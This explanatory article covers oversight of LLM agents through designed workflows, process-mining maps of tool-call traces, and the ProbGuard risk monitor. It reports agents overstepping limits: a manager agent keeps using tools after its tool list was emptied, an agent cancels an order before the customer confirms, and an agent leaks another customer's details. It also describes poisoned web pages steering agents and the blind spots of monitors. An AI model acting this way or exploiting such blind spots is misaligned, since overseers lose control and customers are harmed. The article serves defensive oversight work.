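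A fixed route also leaves some risk. The workflow may always read the order before it pays a refund, but still take the amount from a model that misread the price. AWS still considers fixed workflows useful for well-understood tasks. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, agents that chose their own steps cost more to run than fixed workflows and were often fragile, because tool calls failed from errors in syntax or meaning.

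A company can answer AWS's objection by prescribing only the steps with serious consequences. Five tools over eight steps give 5⁸, or 390,625, possible sequences, and the designed map permits almost none of them. If the only rule is that the agent must read an order before paying any refund, 198,593 sequences remain, just over half, including every sensible way of handling the kettle. *Agentic Business Process Management*, a 2026 research manifesto, calls this approach "framed autonomy".

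In *FlowAgent*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on tasks such as booking a hospital appointment. Each step has a list of the steps that must come before it. The agent cannot book until it has searched for free appointments, and it cannot search until it has checked that the department exists. Otherwise it can answer questions, go back or switch hospitals. The software tells the model which steps are not yet available and rejects any attempt to take them.

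In tests using GPT-4o and the researchers' own set of tasks, FlowAgent succeeded in 67.7 percent of ordinary conversations. The best of three agents that had the procedure only in their instructions succeeded in 62.5 percent. When simulated users changed their minds, skipped ahead or avoided questions, the rates fell to 32.0 and 18.2 percent. The preconditions therefore helped most in conversations that needed flexibility. But the experiment did not include a fully fixed workflow, so it does not measure how much flexibility one would have lost. FlowAgent also failed in about two-thirds of the difficult conversations, although newer models would probably do better.

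A few rules can be enough. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added four checks to the tools that change data in τ²-bench's airline tasks. Almost all the improvement in task success came from one check, which blocked cancellations of bookings that did not qualify for cancellation. The shop's equivalent would be the rule about reading the order, together with its limits on amounts and recipients.

### How traces become a map

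Process mining is an established field that reconstructs business procedures from event logs. Its simplest map is the directly-follows graph, which has one node for each kind of step. The arrow from one node to another shows how many times the second step came directly after the first in the traces. The discovered map in the table is one of these graphs. Its branch frequencies are the transition probabilities that a detector can use as a baseline.

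Merging traces this way can create routes that no run took. In the table, one arrow leads from `lookup_customer` to `search_web`, and another leads from `search_web` to `issue_refund`. Together they form a route to a refund that skips `read_order`. If each choice depended only on the previous tool, the share of runs taking that route would be

$$\frac{5}{100}\times\frac{12}{20}=0.03$$

The agent read the order in all 100 runs, but a manager looking at the map might conclude that it pays 3 percent of customers without checking their orders. The map doesn't show that the order was always read because it treats a search before `read_order` and a search after it as the same state.

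*Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) avoids the problem by defining each state as the full list of tool calls so far. The kettle map then has 12 states instead of 5, and every route on it was taken by a real run. But two runs that differ by one early search share no states after it, so the map grows with almost every new variation. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found its detailed graphs hard to compare between agents and added a shorter summary of each run.

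The shop could instead define a state by three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent has read the order, whether it has read an outside web page, and whether it has paid. This gives eight possible states, six of which occur in the 100 runs. No arrow on this map leads to a state in which the agent has paid but not read the order. The map shows that 17 of the 97 refunds came after the agent had read an outside page. The tool-by-tool map shows only 12 of these, because in the other 5 runs the agent read the order between the search and the payment.

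In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, IBM researchers Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) used process mining to find unintended behaviour in a small system of agents. They ran a calculator application 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. One agent was supposed to break up expressions that contained brackets, another was supposed to do the arithmetic, and a manager was instructed only to delegate. The resulting map showed that the manager used the arithmetic tools itself in most runs. Less often, the arithmetic agent used the tool for brackets, because the model had added brackets that were not in the sum.

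The researchers then gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools. A new map showed that the manager still used some tools, and it stopped only after they had also rewritten its instructions. The maps helped the researchers find the fault and check each repair. A company using agents for higher-stakes work than arithmetic should also have a gateway refuse the manager's tool calls, since the manager may not follow the rewritten instructions in every run.

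### A branch is not a reason

After the division step, sometimes the arithmetic agent did the addition and sometimes the manager did. Fournier and colleagues used a language model to find the instruction that caused this. It found a sentence saying that addition comes after division, which explains why addition came next but not why the agent doing it varied.

The kettle map has the same limitation. It shows that the agent searched the web after 15 of the 100 order lookups. Neither the map nor the audit trail shows whether a customer's remark or random token sampling led to each search. The model's written reasoning could suggest possible causes but would not confirm them.

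Even when one tool call directly follows another, it may not depend on it. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) compared ways of finding which calls depend on earlier ones, using 15,775 known dependencies in travel-booking dialogues. When they assumed that each call depended on the one directly before it, only 58.4 percent of the links they drew were real. Their own rule links two calls only if the later one uses a value that the rule traces to the earlier one. It found 94.3 percent of the real links, and 92.8 percent of the links it drew were real. In the shop, a refund needs the price from `read_order` but nothing from `search_web`, even though a search came directly before 12 of the refunds.

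TraceCompiler uses these links to turn discovered maps into designed ones. In one test, an agent asked people for money through the payment service Venmo in three recorded runs. Removing retries and other unnecessary steps reduced 34 calls to 11. The agent had found the recipient in the Venmo friends list in two runs and in the phone's contacts in the third, so El Yadouni and Li first concluded that the workflow needed both routes. Testing each route separately showed that the phone's contacts alone would have worked in all three runs. The traces could not show this because they recorded only the route the agent took.

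TraceCompiler also built the workflow from two of the three runs at a time, and each version was tested on the remaining run. The workflow passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came in the test where the third run needed the phone's contacts and neither of the other two had used them. The workflow stopped and escalated the request instead of guessing whom to ask for money. In a second case, TraceCompiler produced no workflow because the recordings did not show whether the agent had added songs to a playlist or removed them. Stopping in such cases is important for a shop that wants to automate refunds from old traces, because a wrong guess about a missing branch could send money to the wrong person.

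### Predicting an unsafe state

A discovered map can also estimate where a run is heading. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor, first called Pro2Guard, that intervenes when the risk of an unsafe outcome becomes too high. An expert defines the unsafe state and the yes-or-no facts that make up the other states. The software then counts the transitions in recorded runs and estimates the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$:

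$$\hat P(j\mid i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times that move occurred, $n_i$ is the number of recorded moves out of state $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of moves from state $i$ that the expert considers possible. The added 1 serves the same purpose as in the transition baseline. The result is a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The risk $r(i)$ of eventually reaching the unsafe state follows from the risks of the next states:

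$$r(i)=\sum_j \hat P(j\mid i)\,r(j)$$

The risk is 1 in the unsafe state and 0 once a run has ended safely. Suppose the shop defines an attempt to email a stranger as unsafe. At each step after it has read a web page, the agent has a 2 percent chance of attempting such an email, a 38 percent chance of ending safely and a 60 percent chance of staying in the same state. The risk is then 0.02/(1 − 0.6), or 5 percent. At each step before it has read a page, the agent has a 20 percent chance of reading one, a 30 percent chance of ending safely and a 50 percent chance of staying in the same state. The risk at that point is (0.2 × 0.05)/(1 − 0.5), or 2 percent.

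ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of remaining safe falls below a threshold. Reading a web page lowers that probability from 98 to 95 percent, so with a threshold of 96 percent, ProbGuard would intervene in every run that reads one, even though 95 percent of those runs would have ended safely. It cannot identify the dangerous runs unless the state includes something that distinguishes them, such as whether the page came from an approved site.

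Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household robot that GPT-4o-mini controlled. They learned each task's map from 30 runs. ProbGuard could either stop a risky run or add a warning to the model's context and let it continue:

| Monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the run | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the run | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
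| Stops the run | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the run | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the model | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at the strictest setting prevented nearly all the harm but also most of the work. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100 percent, so apparently every run was either unsafe or completed safely. If so, more than half of the runs that the strictest monitor stopped would have finished safely. Warnings preserved far more of the work, but the model could ignore them, and about one run in seven was unsafe with warnings.

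False alarms also limited the results in a driving simulator, where the monitor watched conventional driving software. At a threshold of 30 percent, it raised no false alarms in the safe test drives and warned of every violation 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. At 70 percent, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive, so its warnings were not useful.

Thirty runs are also few for estimating risk. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks, with an allowed error of 10 percentage points, would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. With so little data, the 1 added to each count can affect the estimates more than the recorded behaviour does. If a state has 30 recorded moves and four possible successors, a move that has never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3 percent. That alone could push a run below a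 strict threshold. More data would not correct badly chosen states, like those that created the imaginary route to an unchecked refund.

### Routes missing from the map

A discovered map covers only a small part of what an agent could do. At 1,000 conversations a day, the shop handles 365,000 a year, so even if no two took the same route, a year of conversations would not cover all 390,625 possible sequences of eight calls. In practice most conversations follow a few common routes, so rare ones may not appear for months. Arguments add more possibilities, since a refund of up to £50 can be any of 5,000 amounts in whole pence.

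The limit of about $3/n$ for events that have never happened also applies to unseen branches, and a short calculation explains it. If a branch's true frequency is $p$, the chance of missing it in 300 independent runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If a branch never appears in 300 runs, then with 95 percent confidence it occurs in at most about 1 percent of runs. In the shop, that could still mean ten conversations a day. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 runs in which the branch never appears. Each of ProbGuard's household maps is based on 30 runs, so the limit for a branch missing from one of them is about 9.5 percent.

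Only runs that reach the branching point count toward the calculation. In the IBM experiment, 122 of the 290 runs reached the split between the arithmetic agent and the manager. The researchers calculated that ruling out an unseen branch with a frequency of 1 percent would take another 176 runs through that point, or about 418 more runs in total. A shop that wants to know what its agent does after a supervisor refuses a refund might have to wait a long time for 300 refusals, or stage them on a test system.

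Frequencies also depend on the model and the software around it. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) compares maps of programming agents. Maps of runs with the model Devstral averaged 72.5 nodes in the program OpenHands and 23.5 in another, SWE-agent. Within OpenHands, the average ranged from 19.5 to 72.5 depending on the model. A team that changes either the model or the software should assume its old frequencies no longer apply.

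A decision map can change even when the agent's behavior stays the same. Suppose a shop's agent pays a refund in 90 percent of refund conversations and never in delivery conversations. If 60 percent of conversations are about refunds and the rest are about delivery, the agent pays in 54 percent of all conversations. If the share of refund conversations rises to 80 percent after Christmas, the agent pays in 72 percent. Somebody who looks only at a single map of all conversations might think the agent has become more generous, so the shop should draw a separate map for each kind of request.

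These frequencies do not limit what an attacker can do. The 1 percent limit applies only if future runs arise in the same way as past ones, but an attacker chooses the text that the agent reads. A route from `search_web` to an email containing a stranger's address may never occur in ordinary use, yet appear in every run that opens a poisoned page. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, even without an attacker. To look for such routes, the shop has to examine what its rules permit, as Tiffany and colleagues did for Sapien.

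### Using maps to set controls

A discovered map is still a good starting point for tests, because it shows how to reach the steps where an agent should stop and check. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built maps of four τ³-bench customer-service agents from conversations alone. A language model labeled each reply by its purpose, and each label became a node. The testing program then went to each node and did something unusual, such as withdrawing a request just before confirming it.

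In one test of the retail agent, a simulated customer asked to cancel an order and then changed her mind at the confirmation step, but the agent had already cancelled the $360.55 order before asking her to confirm. In another test, the agent refused to discuss another customer's order but revealed that customer's user ID, city and postcode. A decision map might show this reply only as a refusal, so staff would have to read the text to notice the leak.

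With up to 50 tests per agent, the method covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 different checks. Tests that a model wrote from the same conversations without a map covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer. An automated reviewer reported faults in 81 test runs across the four agents and five repetitions, but Lin and colleagues confirmed only 43 by hand. Anyone using this method should therefore have a person check each reported fault.

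Maps also help the shop decide where to require approval. Staff can mark the steps nobody can undo, such as `issue_refund` and `send_email`, and look at the routes that lead to them. If the main concern is instructions planted in web pages, the shop could require approval only for refunds issued after the agent reads an outside page. In the kettle runs, that would mean 17 approvals instead of 97. Malicious instructions in customers' messages could still affect the other 80 refunds, so the shop would have to keep its existing limits on refund amounts.

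Unused branches can reveal unnecessary permissions. If the agent never searches the web in 300 delivery conversations, the shop can reasonably remove that tool from delivery tasks. The true need could still be as high as 1 percent, so at 400 delivery questions a day, staff might have to handle four conversations that the agent could otherwise have finished. That is little extra work for closing off a source of prompt injections. The same 300 runs would be poor evidence that nobody will exploit the permission if the shop leaves it in place.

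A company can also compare the discovered map with the designed one, which process miners call conformance checking. *AgentLTL* (2026) applies this to agents' tool calls. In its example, an agent gives the same answer in two runs but looks up supporting evidence in only one. Both runs would pass a test of the final answer, but the run without the lookup would fail a check of the steps. In the shop, such a check could find refunds that were correct only by luck because the agent paid before reading the order.

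When the supplier offers a new model, the shop can run the same 300 requests through the old and new versions on a test system and compare the two maps. If the share of runs that search the web before paying rises from 5 to 10 percent, the change is unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 1 to 2 percent, or from 3 runs to 6, could easily be chance. The shop should therefore read every new trace that contains a rare but expensive step, such as an attempted refund above the price paid, instead of waiting for a clear difference in frequency.
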